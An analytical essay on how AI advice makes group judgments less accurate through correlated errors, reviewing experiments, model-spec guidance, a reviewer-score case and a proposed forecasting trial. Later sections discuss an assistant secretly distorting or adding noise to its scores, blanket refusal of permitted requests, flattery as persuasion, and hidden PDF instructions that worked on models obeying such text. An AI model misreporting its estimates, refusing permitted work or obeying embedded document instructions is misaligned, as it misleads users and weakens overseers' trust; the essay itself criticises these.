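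AI models have become more accurate than people at many tasks, and this also limits the tree. Let h be each human's chance of being right and p the AI's. If all their errors are independent, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only when

p/(1 − p) < [h/(1 − h)]².

The right-hand side is squared because it takes two humans to outvote the AI. If people are right 70% of the time, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone as long as the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is right about 87% of the time. An organisation might still choose the tree, despite its lower accuracy, because it guarantees that a human approves every decision.

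## Withholding the number, giving a range or showing several answers

When people consult an assistant in private, nobody can make them form their own judgment first, but a developer can still choose what the assistant tells them. The assistant can present evidence without a conclusion, give a range instead of a single figure, show several answers, or vary its answer from user to user.

These forms of answer might protect a group in two ways. In the example of the 25 analysts, the adviser's error adds 25w² to the squared error of the group's average, where w is the weight on advice. A less definite answer might lower w. Varied answers might reduce the 25 by giving the analysts different errors, which would partly cancel in the average.

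### Answers that replace "I don't know"

A direct answer from an AI can lead people to answer a question they would otherwise have declined. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the study's chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In an experiment with 310 people, those working alone declined 44% of the time, and those who could consult the AI declined 3%.

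Three further experiments also measured accuracy. When no money was at stake, people were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% of the time with the AI. Only one of the experiments measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made those with the AI more accurate, partly because they asked it less often. But they still rarely declined to answer. When the advice appeared automatically and money was at stake, 7% of responses were "I don't know" or similar, compared with 39% without the AI.

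A group benefits when people who don't know an answer abstain. Suppose 10 people out of 100 know the colour of the uniform. If the other 90 abstain, the group gets it right. If the 90 guess, their votes will probably scatter over several colours, and the right one may still win. If they all adopt the same wrong answer from a chatbot, the wrong answer wins by 90 votes to 10.

The experiments measured how people respond to a wrong answer from an AI, not how often they would get one. The newer models the researchers checked were frequently right on five of the six questions. When an AI is usually right, people would often be sensible to answer rather than abstain. Nobody has tested whether they would abstain as rarely with such an AI as they did in the experiments.

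### Evidence without a conclusion

If the cooperative's members ask an assistant whether a builder's bid will cover the cost of a new roof, it could list what similar roofs cost and how often the builder has gone over budget, without giving its own answer. The members would then have to weigh this evidence themselves. They might weigh it differently from one another, which would make their errors less correlated.

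Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate, with help from an AI that searched the web. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the level of agreement among the runs as its confidence. They focused on 280 sentences where that confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, so following it was risky.

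Ten separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the AI's output, or none of it. Only search results with selected quotations significantly raised average accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they were right significantly less often than unaided people.

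In a later round, the researchers collected enough judgments from people who saw the evidence to take majority votes. Individuals were right about 75% of the time on the same 280 sentences, and majorities about 85%. A majority of five independent people with that individual accuracy would be right about 90% of the time, so their errors were probably somewhat correlated, but voting still helped considerably. Unaided majorities had been right 71.3% of the time in the first round, but the raters had gained practice since then. The researchers had too few judgments to calculate majority votes for people who saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show that evidence preserves independence better than a verdict does.

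The results also changed with practice. In a final round with more experienced raters, seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Evidence without a recommendation may not help enough when time is short. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children and a limited time to decide on treatments such as blood transfusion. A summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions, but a summary with a recommendation did, even though the recommendations were occasionally wrong. However, the difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant, and the study was small enough that it could easily have missed a benefit from the summary alone. The recommendation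 also appeared at the end of each case, so many of the clinicians had made an initial decision before seeing it.

Choosing the evidence can steer people as effectively as giving a verdict. Suppose five of ten similar roofs went over budget, and the assistant tells all 101 members about the same four roofs, three of which went over. Every member now has reason to think an overrun is likely, and may feel that they reached this conclusion independently. One remedy is "evaluative AI", which *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes as giving evidence for and against each possible outcome. This makes one-sided selection less likely, but the AI still chooses the evidence for each side.

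How wide a selection do chatbots draw on? Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, put 200 versions of a request about each of 155 topics to 27 models. They split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They then calculated

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Ten equally common claims score 10. If one of the ten makes up 91% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is only about 1.6.

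The most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, so the search results were at least 18.7% more varied than any model's. The University of Copenhagen's own summary, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), says GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied, but by these scores the difference was about 16%. Variety had increased over three years in most model families, and it was greater when models could draw on web pages.

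The study did not check whether the claims were true. It also doesn't measure how much evidence two users share, because few people read 40 web pages or ask the same question 200 ways. People who all read the first search result also share evidence. But a group that relies on one chatbot probably draws on a somewhat narrower pool of claims than a group whose members search widely.

### A range or a probability

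A range shows how uncertain the adviser is, but it still has a midpoint. If the assistant tells all 25 analysts that sales will be between 92 and 108, they can move towards 100, just as if it had given that figure alone. A probability distribution has an average that people can adopt in the same way, and "a 70% chance" is already a point estimate.

An analyst who uses a range correctly may even be led to the weight that harms the group. Suppose the assistant correctly gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 92 and 108. An analyst can infer that the assistant's error variance is about 25 and give its estimate a weight of 0.8, which is best for the analyst's own accuracy. If every analyst does this, the group's squared error rises from 4 to 16.16, as before.

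Ranges help more when the adviser's accuracy varies from question to question. Suppose its error variance is 4 on half the questions and 46 on the other half, so the average is still 25. Analysts who can't tell the questions apart give the adviser a weight of 0.8 on every question. With accurate ranges, they can give it 0.96 on the easy questions and 0.68 on the hard ones. An analyst's own error then falls from 20 to about 17.7, and the group's falls from 16.16 to about 12.8. The group's error is still about three times what it would be without advice.

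When the question is a choice between categories, an AI can give a list of possible answers instead of a range. A conformal prediction set is a list that gets longer when the AI is less certain, so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It might contain one breed for a clear photograph of a dog and five for a blurred one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a randomised trial with three classification tasks, in which people were more accurate with these sets than with lists of a fixed length.

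That trial studied individuals. In a group, members could choose different answers from the same list, which would preserve some independence, though some people may just pick the first item. But when the list omits the right answer, everybody who trusts it will be wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory doesn't determine how a person should best use such a list.

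The evidence on showing an AI's confidence is mixed. In the photograph experiment, showing it seemed to remove the harm to simulated groups. But in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, people who saw a verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people, even though the scores were fairly accurate and all low.

### Several answers at once

Showing several answers can reveal uncertainty. But if the answers agree, they may persuade people more than a single answer would.

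*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested both effects with 348 people in Japan. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They predicted first, then saw advice and could change their answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Some participants saw one adviser, some three and some five.

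Before the advice, people were right 64% of the time. On incomes, median accuracy after the advice was about 74% for people with three advisers and 71% for those with one. On dating, the medians were 68% and 64%. Three advisers did not significantly improve predictions of reoffending, and five were no better than three in any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table gives average rates for people who saw three.

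| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AIs' answer when all three agreed | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority's answer when one AI dissented | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept their own right answer when all three AIs were wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept their own right answer when two of three AIs were wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |

A single dissenter among five advisers also made people switch less often, most clearly when the questions were about reoffending and dating. People switched even less when the advisers split three to two, but the advice then no longer made them significantly more accurate. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed them.

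Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right about 93% of the time when they agree. But Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably correlated, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Some participants wrote that they had treated the advisers' answers as votes, while others wrote that they felt pressure to go along with them.

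The experiment drew each participant's advisers separately and did not combine the participants' answers. Suppose instead that a whole group sees the same three advisers, and that 64% of its members are right beforehand. By the rates in the table, if all three advisers are wrong, only 13% to 27% of the group will finish with the right answer. If one adviser dissents from a wrong majority, 38% to 48% will. One dissenting AI would save many individual answers, but a vote would still go the wrong way in all three tasks. (People are probably right less than 64% of the time on questions that mislead the AIs, so even these figures may be too high.)

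*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, from September 2026, examines how often users should expect to see disagreement among independent advisers who are each right with the same probability, above one half. As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible division, with at least two advisers on each side, both become almost certain. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a division about 61% of the time.

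The paper proves that the two probabilities approach certainty at rates that cross at p = 4/5. With each added adviser, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks by a factor of roughly 2√(p(1 − p)), and the chance of a unanimous or nearly unanimous panel by a factor of roughly p. These are equal when

2√(p(1 − p)) = p,

which gives p = 4/5. If the advisers are at least that accurate, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible division, however large the panel. If they are less accurate, division eventually becomes at least as likely as a correct majority. This happens with 14 advisers when p is 0.7 and with only six when p is 0.6.

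A divided panel can therefore be working well. Once a user sees the votes, the probability that the majority is right depends on its margin. When p is 0.7, an eight-to-six majority leads by two votes, so the odds that it is right are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84.5%. The probability for a panel of 14 before anyone has seen its votes is 93.8%. An assistant that shows several answers could report a figure like this, which people are unlikely to work out for themselves.

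When AIs make correlated errors, they are more often unanimous in a mistake, and visible disagreement between them was also rarer in the paper's simulations. People follow unanimous advice most readily, so several similar AIs could pass on a shared mistake more effectively than one AI could.

Adding advisers may also leave less weight on people's own judgments. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who saw advice from a personal AI alone moved about 41% of the way towards it. When they saw recommendations from both a personal AI and a company's AI, they put about two-thirds of the weight on the advice and only a third on their own first forecast. These figures come from different calculations, so the comparison is rough. But if a second opinion does raise the total weight on advice this much, errors the two AIs share will count for more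 in the group's average.

Showing people opposing arguments seems to avoid this problem, but it can also remove the benefit of correct advice. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, one group saw two versions of the AI's analysis, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. They did no worse than unaided people when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but no better when it was right. They may have ignored both arguments. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, however, debate between two AIs did raise accuracy, so the benefit may depend on how much people already know or can look up.

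### Different answers for different users

If an assistant gives users different answers, the users need not all make the same errors. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tried this with short stories. An earlier experiment had found that writers wrote more similar stories when they received AI plot ideas that all came from one prompt. Wan and Kalman created ten AI characters with different backgrounds and tastes, and had each suggest 30 plots. They asked 97 people to write a story with no AI plots, the option of one, or the option of up to five.

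On average, the stories' similarity to their group's mean was 90.6 out of 100 without AI plots, 90.1 with one and 90.2 with up to five. None of these differences was significant, whereas AI plots had raised similarity by 0.7 to 0.9 points in the earlier experiment. The sample was small, so a modest loss of variety could have gone unnoticed. Stories also have no right answer, so variety may be valuable in itself, whereas it helps a group of forecasters only if their errors cancel.

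*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) reports a simulation of 100 research teams in which varied advice didn't always help. Each team made 20 linked yes-or-no decisions, and an AI could advise on ten of them. Giving every team the currently most successful team's choices reduced the variety of approaches by about 25% on average. Drawing the advice at random from the top tenth of teams helped only when the ten decisions the AI advised on could be made largely separately from the other ten. Otherwise, a choice that had worked for one team often didn't suit another. Personalised advice helped in more cases, but the simulated AI knew each team's situation perfectly.

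The analysts' example shows how much random variation can achieve. Suppose that 16 of the adviser's error variance of 25 is common to all its answers, and the other 9 varies each time somebody asks. The common part might come from a mistaken belief about the market, and the varying part from chance in how the model composes its answer. All 25 analysts give the advice a weight of 0.8 and have no shared bias. If each of them gets a separate answer, the varying part shrinks to 9/25 in their average, and the group's squared error is

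0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × (16 + 9/25) ≈ 10.6.

| What the analysts receive | Error of one analyst | Error of the group |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 100 | 4 |
| One answer, the same for everyone | 20 | 16.16 |
| A separate answer for each analyst | 20 | 10.63 |
| The average of many answers, the same for everyone | 14.24 | 10.40 |

Giving each analyst a different random answer from the assistant removes about a third of the group's error. Giving everyone the average of many such answers removes slightly more, and also makes each analyst's own forecast more accurate.

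The AI's averaged answer is a better forecast than a single answer, so an analyst who knows this should raise its weight from 0.8 to about 0.86. If all the analysts do this, the group's error rises from 10.4 to about 12, which is worse than with separate answers at the old weight. The manager can avoid this by averaging the analysts' unaided forecasts and combining the result with the AI's averaged answer once. If the AI's answer gets the best weight, 0.2, the group's error is 3.2.

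Neither method reduces the error that all the answers share. If analysts give the advice a weight of 0.8, the group's error cannot fall below 0.8² × 16, or about 10.2, even with a million analysts and a million separate answers. In this example, the errors of any two answers have a correlation of 16/25, or 0.64, close to the 0.68 measured between copies of one model in simulated prediction markets. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, likewise found that leading models often returned to a few standard answers when many were valid. Using several companies' models would remove only part of the common error, because their errors are correlated too.

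## What AI developers tell their models about influencing many people

The company that develops an assistant decides which of these forms of answer it normally gives, and that decision affects everyone who asks. OpenAI has published the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude, to describe how their models should behave. Both companies use these documents in training and admit that their models don't always follow them.

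### The two documents

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes considering the people an answer affects and following relevant professional norms.

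In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said it wanted its models to help users "make their own best decisions" and to avoid steering them with an agenda. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists the principle of helping users understand and decide for themselves among the additions to the Model Spec, although the idea was already in the 2025 post.

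Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, models should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). It also should not act on guesses about their deeper wishes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but the user makes the decision.

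In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the revision left these commitments unchanged. They would cover a campaign that used ChatGPT to mislead voters. They are harder to apply to an assistant that gives thousands of reviewers its honest opinion of the papers they are reviewing, because this makes the reviewers' errors more alike without manipulating anyone.

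Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage that gives two reasons for Claude to be honest, the place of honesty in ordinary human ethics and Claude's influence on society. Under the constitution, Claude should also be reticent on contested topics. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this means Claude should present balanced perspectives instead of arguing for one.

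The same article points out that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony ahead of individual autonomy. This matters here because an assistant can respect every group member's autonomy and still make the group less accurate, as the 25 analysts' assistant did. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations to see how often AI undermines users' judgment of their beliefs, values or actions, and found that the potential for this appears to be increasing. But a search for bad conversations would miss the analysts' problem, since all 25 of their conversations could be good.

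### A reviewer asks for a score

Suppose a conference reviewer uploads a paper and asks an assistant, "What score should I give this paper?"

Under the Model Spec, faithfulness to intent favours giving a number, because the reviewer asked for one. The request is also explicit enough to count as asking for the model's opinion. Supporting agency favours helping the reviewer work out a score, perhaps by going through the conference's criteria one at a time. Care extends to the paper's authors, who may lose a publication if three reviewers repeat one model's mistake.

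The warning about paternalism means that the assistant should not settle this conflict by deciding for the reviewer that independence matters more than a quick answer. It can mention that the other reviewers may be asking the same model, and then let the reviewer choose. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The reviewer's question would make a better example, because every answer to it compromises one of the Spec's goals.

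Claude's constitution supports a slightly different response. If a paper's merit counts as a contested topic, Claude should set out the strengths and weaknesses and leave the score to the reviewer. Lawfare compares this reticence to political liberalism, which looks for principles that people with different worldviews can all accept. Reticence makes sense for a question about abortion, but the case for it is weaker when reviewers disagree about whether an experiment had enough participants, because those reviewers mostly share a worldview. And if the reviewer asks whether Claude has an opinion of the paper, it would be dishonest for Claude to pretend that it has none.

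The conference's rules may determine whether an assistant should suggest a score for a paper. Even ICML's more permissive policy barred reviewers from using AI to judge a paper. An assistant that knows about such a rule should decline to suggest a score and help with whatever the rule allows. Declining fits the Spec's emphasis on professional norms.

A conference can also build its own reviewing tool on a company's model. In OpenAI's chain of command, the developer of an application outranks its users, so a tool instructed not to suggest scores should refuse even a reviewer who insists. Text inside an uploaded paper has no such authority. OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions in documents unless someone with authority has told them otherwise. An organiser therefore can't rely on a line in the PDF that asks the assistant to let reviewers judge first. (The hidden instructions with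 which ICML caught rule-breakers worked only on models that obeyed such text.)

### The case for holding back

The argument for withholding an AI's score starts from the fact that asking for one doesn't harm any single reviewer. Suppose an editor averages the scores of four reviewers, and the right score is the one a very large panel of independent reviewers would give. Each reviewer's own score has an error variance of 1 (a typical miss of one point), the AI's has an error variance of 0.8, and all these errors are unrelated. A reviewer who wants the most accurate score should combine the two, giving the AI's a weight of 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56.

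| Reviewers who ask the AI | Squared error of each one who asks | Squared error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.296 |

The first reviewer who consults the AI makes the panel more accurate, and the second makes little difference. The third and fourth make it less accurate, and once all four have consulted the AI, the panel does worse than it would have without it. Yet the fourth reviewer gains as much as the first, cutting their own squared error from 1 to 0.44. The reviewers have no selfish reason to stop, and they can't see the harm to the authors and the conference.

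A colleague who offers opinions too freely might affect a few papers a year. ICML 2026 had almost 18,000 reviewers, and an assistant that habitually volunteered a score would affect every one of them who used it. The developer can also see more easily than any reviewer that many people are asking the same thing. It therefore seems reasonable to expect the developer, rather than individual reviewers, to consider the total effect.

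### Objections

Holding back denies the reviewer a better answer than they would reach alone, and it may not protect any panel's independence, because not everyone who asks for a score sits on one. A student may be practising on a published paper, or an author may want to know how a draft would fare. The assistant usually can't tell. OpenAI notes that a model running inside another company's application can't know whether there is a separate user, let alone what that user does with the output.

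Suppose the assistant must either answer all such requests or refuse them all. By a rough calculation, refusing all four members of the panel lowers the panel's squared error from 0.296 to 0.25, or by about 0.012 per request. Refusing someone who will act alone raises that person's squared error by about 0.56, which is 48 times as much. If the panel's decision matters no more than one person's, refusing every request does more good than harm only when at least 98% of the requests come from panels on which everybody asks. If the panel's decision matters 48 times as much, the threshold falls to 50%.

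Blanket refusal therefore looks like a mistake for an assistant that can't tell who is asking. This changes if the stakes are high and there are clear signs of who is asking, or if the rules forbid the question anyway, as they do for jurors.

If only one company's assistant refuses, a group's errors can even become more alike. Suppose two of the four reviewers use one assistant, the other two use an equally accurate one, and the assistants' errors correlate at 0.6. The panel's squared error is about 0.247. If the first assistant refuses and its two users switch to the second, the squared error rises to 0.296.

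A company that refused would probably also lose business to competitors. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". This market pressure protects users from needless restrictions, but it would equally penalise a restriction that protected a group, because no single reviewer is paying for a more accurate panel.

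### Offering a choice

The assistant could instead ask, "Do you want to write down your own view first?" A reviewer who says no gets the score immediately. This avoids most of the paternalism because the assistant raises a consideration and lets the reviewer decide. It is also close to what the Model Spec recommends.

The offer can help even if many reviewers turn it down. If each of the four reviewers in the example has an even chance of submitting a score uninfluenced by the AI, the panel's expected squared error is about 0.227, lower than if all of them asked (0.296) or none did (0.25). As with the analysts' forecasts, the assistant should suggest submitting the first score unchanged and, where the rules allow, reporting the AI's opinion separately.

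This is an optimistic picture. The question doesn't help a panel whose members all say no, and reviewers close to a deadline will mostly say no. Those who say yes may be the careful ones, who needed the prompt least. If the question appears too often, people will dismiss it as they dismiss cookie notices. It would be better for the AI to ask only when it sees signs of a group decision, such as a review form or a mention of a committee, and to remember the answer. The Spec's new guidance on memories seems to allow this, so a reviewer who always wants to judge first could say so once.

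### Declining openly

An assistant that holds back a number should tell the user so and explain why. For example, it could say that it would rather not suggest a score yet because other reviewers of the paper may be asking the same model. The reviewer then knows what is missing and can argue, insist or ask elsewhere.

Hiding or distorting the number, by contrast, would mislead the reviewer. An assistant would do this if it claimed to be unable to judge papers, gave a range of 3 to 7 when its actual estimate was close to 4, or listed only the weaknesses that led to a score it was pretending not to have. Each of these conflicts with the Spec's requirement that a model be truthful about what it knows and how uncertain it is.

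An assistant that deliberately adds a random amount to the score it gives each reviewer is misreporting its opinion, even if the amounts average out to zero. This distortion is more tempting than others because it might help the group by making the reviewers' errors differ, but the reviewer who gets the altered score is worse off and hasn't agreed to the sacrifice. Answers from one model already vary somewhat, and that variation is honest as long as each answer is the model's real estimate at the time.

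Secret adjustments would also be counted in the AI's past errors, spoiling the records a manager needs to decide how much weight to give its advice. Anthropic cites influence on society as a reason for honesty, and that same influence is therefore a reason for the AI to be open about holding back rather than do it secretly.

### What the assistant would need to know

Four facts would let an assistant do better than guess.

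| Fact | Where the assistant might learn it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone will combine this judgment with others | The user's request, an attached form, or a short question to the user | If nobody will, the assistant can simply answer |
| Whether other members use the same model | The organiser, or the records of an official tool | If few do, a direct answer may help the group |
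| Whether the organiser counts the AI separately | The organiser's instructions | If so, the user should submit an unaided judgment |
| What the rules allow | Published rules, or rules the user supplies | If they forbid AI verdicts, the assistant should not give one |

The rules come first because if they ban AI advice, the other answers don't matter. A user can usually say whether there is a committee, but will rarely know what the other members are using or how the organiser treats the AI's opinion. An organiser who runs an official tool can put all four facts into its instructions, but has no way to give them to a chatbot that someone opens at home, where much of the advice is probably given. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Spec, so a conference or forecasting site could ask for a way to provide these facts.

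## How to test an assistant's effect on group accuracy

With all four facts, a developer would still need to know which way of answering makes groups more accurate. Most studies have tested one or two ways and scored only individuals. A single experiment could compare the main ways on the same questions and score both individuals and groups.

### The experiment

Forecasting is the best task to start with, because neither the participants nor the AI can look up the answers. The developer writes 300 questions about numbers that will come out within two months, such as an airport's passenger count for March. It recruits 2,000 people and divides them at random into five sets of 400, which provide six arms. Each person answers 30 questions, so every set produces 40 forecasts per question.

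| Arm | What happens |
|---|---|
| No AI | Participants forecast alone |
| Point estimate | The assistant gives a single figure |
| Spread | The assistant gives a 90% range and no single figure |
| Evidence only | The assistant gives past figures and arguments but no forecast, even on request |
| Judging first | Participants enter a forecast, then consult the point-estimate assistant and may revise |
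| Combining at the end | The developer pools the first forecasts from the judging-first arm and adds the AI's figure once |

Combining the AI's forecast with the human forecasts at the end is worth testing and needs no separate group of participants. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the result, though the study covered only written cases. People who expect advice may put less effort into a first forecast, and comparing those forecasts with the ones from the no-AI arm would show whether they do.

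Participants should talk to the real assistant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed studies of reliance on AI and found that about a third used a simulated assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI were much more persuasive than a fixed message stating the answer, so a test that used a fixed message would probably understate the AI's influence.

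The same study shows why experimenters should not tell participants after each question whether they were right. With that feedback, an AI that was always right persuaded people 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. Most users don't quickly find out whether they were right, so an experiment that told them would overstate how well they resist bad advice.

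Payment should reward accuracy on every question. A prize for the best forecaster tempts people to exaggerate their forecasts, which is why *AI-augmented predictions* drew its winners at random from the top ten. Participants should also have to confirm any number far outside the usual range, because very large errors on one Bitcoin question reversed that study's group result.

Some people in the no-AI arm will consult a chatbot anyway. More than a fifth of surveyed ICML reviewers under a ban admitted doing so. Some people in the advised arms will ignore the assistant. The developer should analyze everyone in the arm they were assigned to. Dropping people who never used the assistant would leave the advised arms with the keener participants, and the developer couldn't identify the matching people to drop from the no-AI arm.

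The developer must also fix the pooling rule in advance. Here the group judgment is the median forecast, and its error is the gap between that forecast and the truth, divided by the quantity's usual monthly change and then squared. When the AI's forecast is combined with the group's at the end, the developer uses half of the questions to estimate how much weight the AI should get, applies that weight to the other half, and then swaps the halves. Choosing and scoring the weight on the same questions would overstate the method's accuracy.

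In that review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online workers. Such participants are adequate for comparing the arms, but a developer whose product serves analysts or scientists should repeat the most important comparison with those users.

### What to measure

For every question, the developer records each forecast, any first forecast, the whole conversation, and the figure the AI gives when asked directly. The developer needs the AI's figure even in the evidence-only arm, where participants never see it. These records are used to calculate individual error, group error, error correlation and weight on advice.

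Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for measuring group accuracy. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people judged AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet those who talked to an AI donated no differently from those who talked to a human or to nobody. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. An assistant could therefore get high ratings for behaviour that spreads its mistakes.

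A change in behaviour doesn't prove that judgment improved. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that most participants moved their investments in the direction the AI recommended, but it detected no improvement in risk-adjusted returns. Better individual judgment can still make the group less accurate, as it did with the 25 analysts.

Error correlation helps to explain such a result, but a single value is hard to interpret because forecasters' errors correlate even without a shared adviser. Since all the arms face the same questions, the developer can compare the correlation in each advised arm with the correlation in the no-AI arm.

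For yes-or-no questions, the developer can compare how often two people are both wrong with how often that would be expected, given the question's difficulty and each person's accuracy. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) did this with forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Members of the same team, who saw one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. Forecasters who shared only their training had no extra errors in common. People may not have joined teams at random, but the measure seems sensitive enough to detect a shared source. The developer should estimate difficulty from the no-AI arm. If the estimate came from the advised participants, a question that the AI had led them all to get wrong would be rated as hard, which would hide the AI's effect.

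The weight people give to advice is hard to measure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final answer near the model's may come from someone who moved a long way toward it or from someone who started there. Only a judgment made before seeing the advice can distinguish these cases, but asking all participants for one would turn every arm into the judging-first arm.

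The no-AI arm can stand in for the missing first judgments. Let F be the median forecast with advice and A the AI's figure. Split the no-AI participants at random into two halves, with medians U₁ and U₂. The arm's overall weight on advice is then approximately

w = Σ(F − U₁)(A − U₂) / Σ(A − U₁)(A − U₂),

with both sums taken over all the questions. If both halves would have said 80, the AI says 100 and the advised participants say 95, one question gives 15 × 20 / (20 × 20) = 0.75. Using two halves matters because the chance error in a single median would appear in both brackets and push w towards 1.

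### Why questions limit precision

Suppose the AI's figure is 5 units too high on one question and everyone gives it a weight of 0.8. If they are otherwise unbiased, their group judgment will be about 4 units too high, whether the group has 50 people or 50,000. Adding participants makes the estimate of this error more precise, but estimating how large the AI's errors usually are requires more questions.

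In the analysts' example, the AI's error has a variance of 25. If an unlimited number of people each give the AI's answer a weight of 0.8, the group's squared error averages 16. If the AI's errors also follow a bell curve, the group's squared error has a standard deviation of about 23 across questions. Its average would then have a standard error of about 9 over six questions and about 1.6 over 196.

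Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two AI models, and it works for two arms as well. The developer subtracts one arm's group error from the other's on each question, which removes much of the variation due to difficulty. If this difference has mean δ and standard deviation s across questions, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ².

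The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With δ = 0.2 and s = 1, n is 7.84/0.04, or about 196.

Adding people reduces only part of s². Suppose 0.8 of the variance comes from the questions and 0.2 from which 40 people happened to answer. Doubling the number of participants would reduce the number of questions needed from 196 to about 176, and an infinite number of participants would reduce it to 157.

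*AI-augmented predictions* calculated that it needed 1,148 participants to detect a small difference in individual accuracy, but every participant answered the same six questions. With s = 1, six questions are enough to reliably detect only a difference in group error of about 1.1 or more. If the 991 people in the final sample had each answered six questions from a pool of 200, each question would still have had about ten forecasts per arm.

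The experiment has 300 questions because it compares each of five arms with the no-AI arm, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Strictly correcting for the five comparisons raises the number of questions needed from 196 to about 292. The questions must also be reasonably unrelated. If they came in sets of five about the same event, and the differences within a set had a correlation of 0.3, 300 questions would provide only as much information as about 136 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions could make the standard error of an AI model's score three times as large.

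### Forming groups from individuals

To test a group of five, the developer draws five of the 40 forecasts for a question and scores their median, then repeats this a few hundred times and averages the scores. The participants never have to meet, and the developer can use the same forecasts to test groups of 3, 11 and 25. *Crowd IQ* (2024) drew 300 random crowds of each size in this way from people who had taken an intelligence test, and found that the gains from adding members levelled off at about 14.

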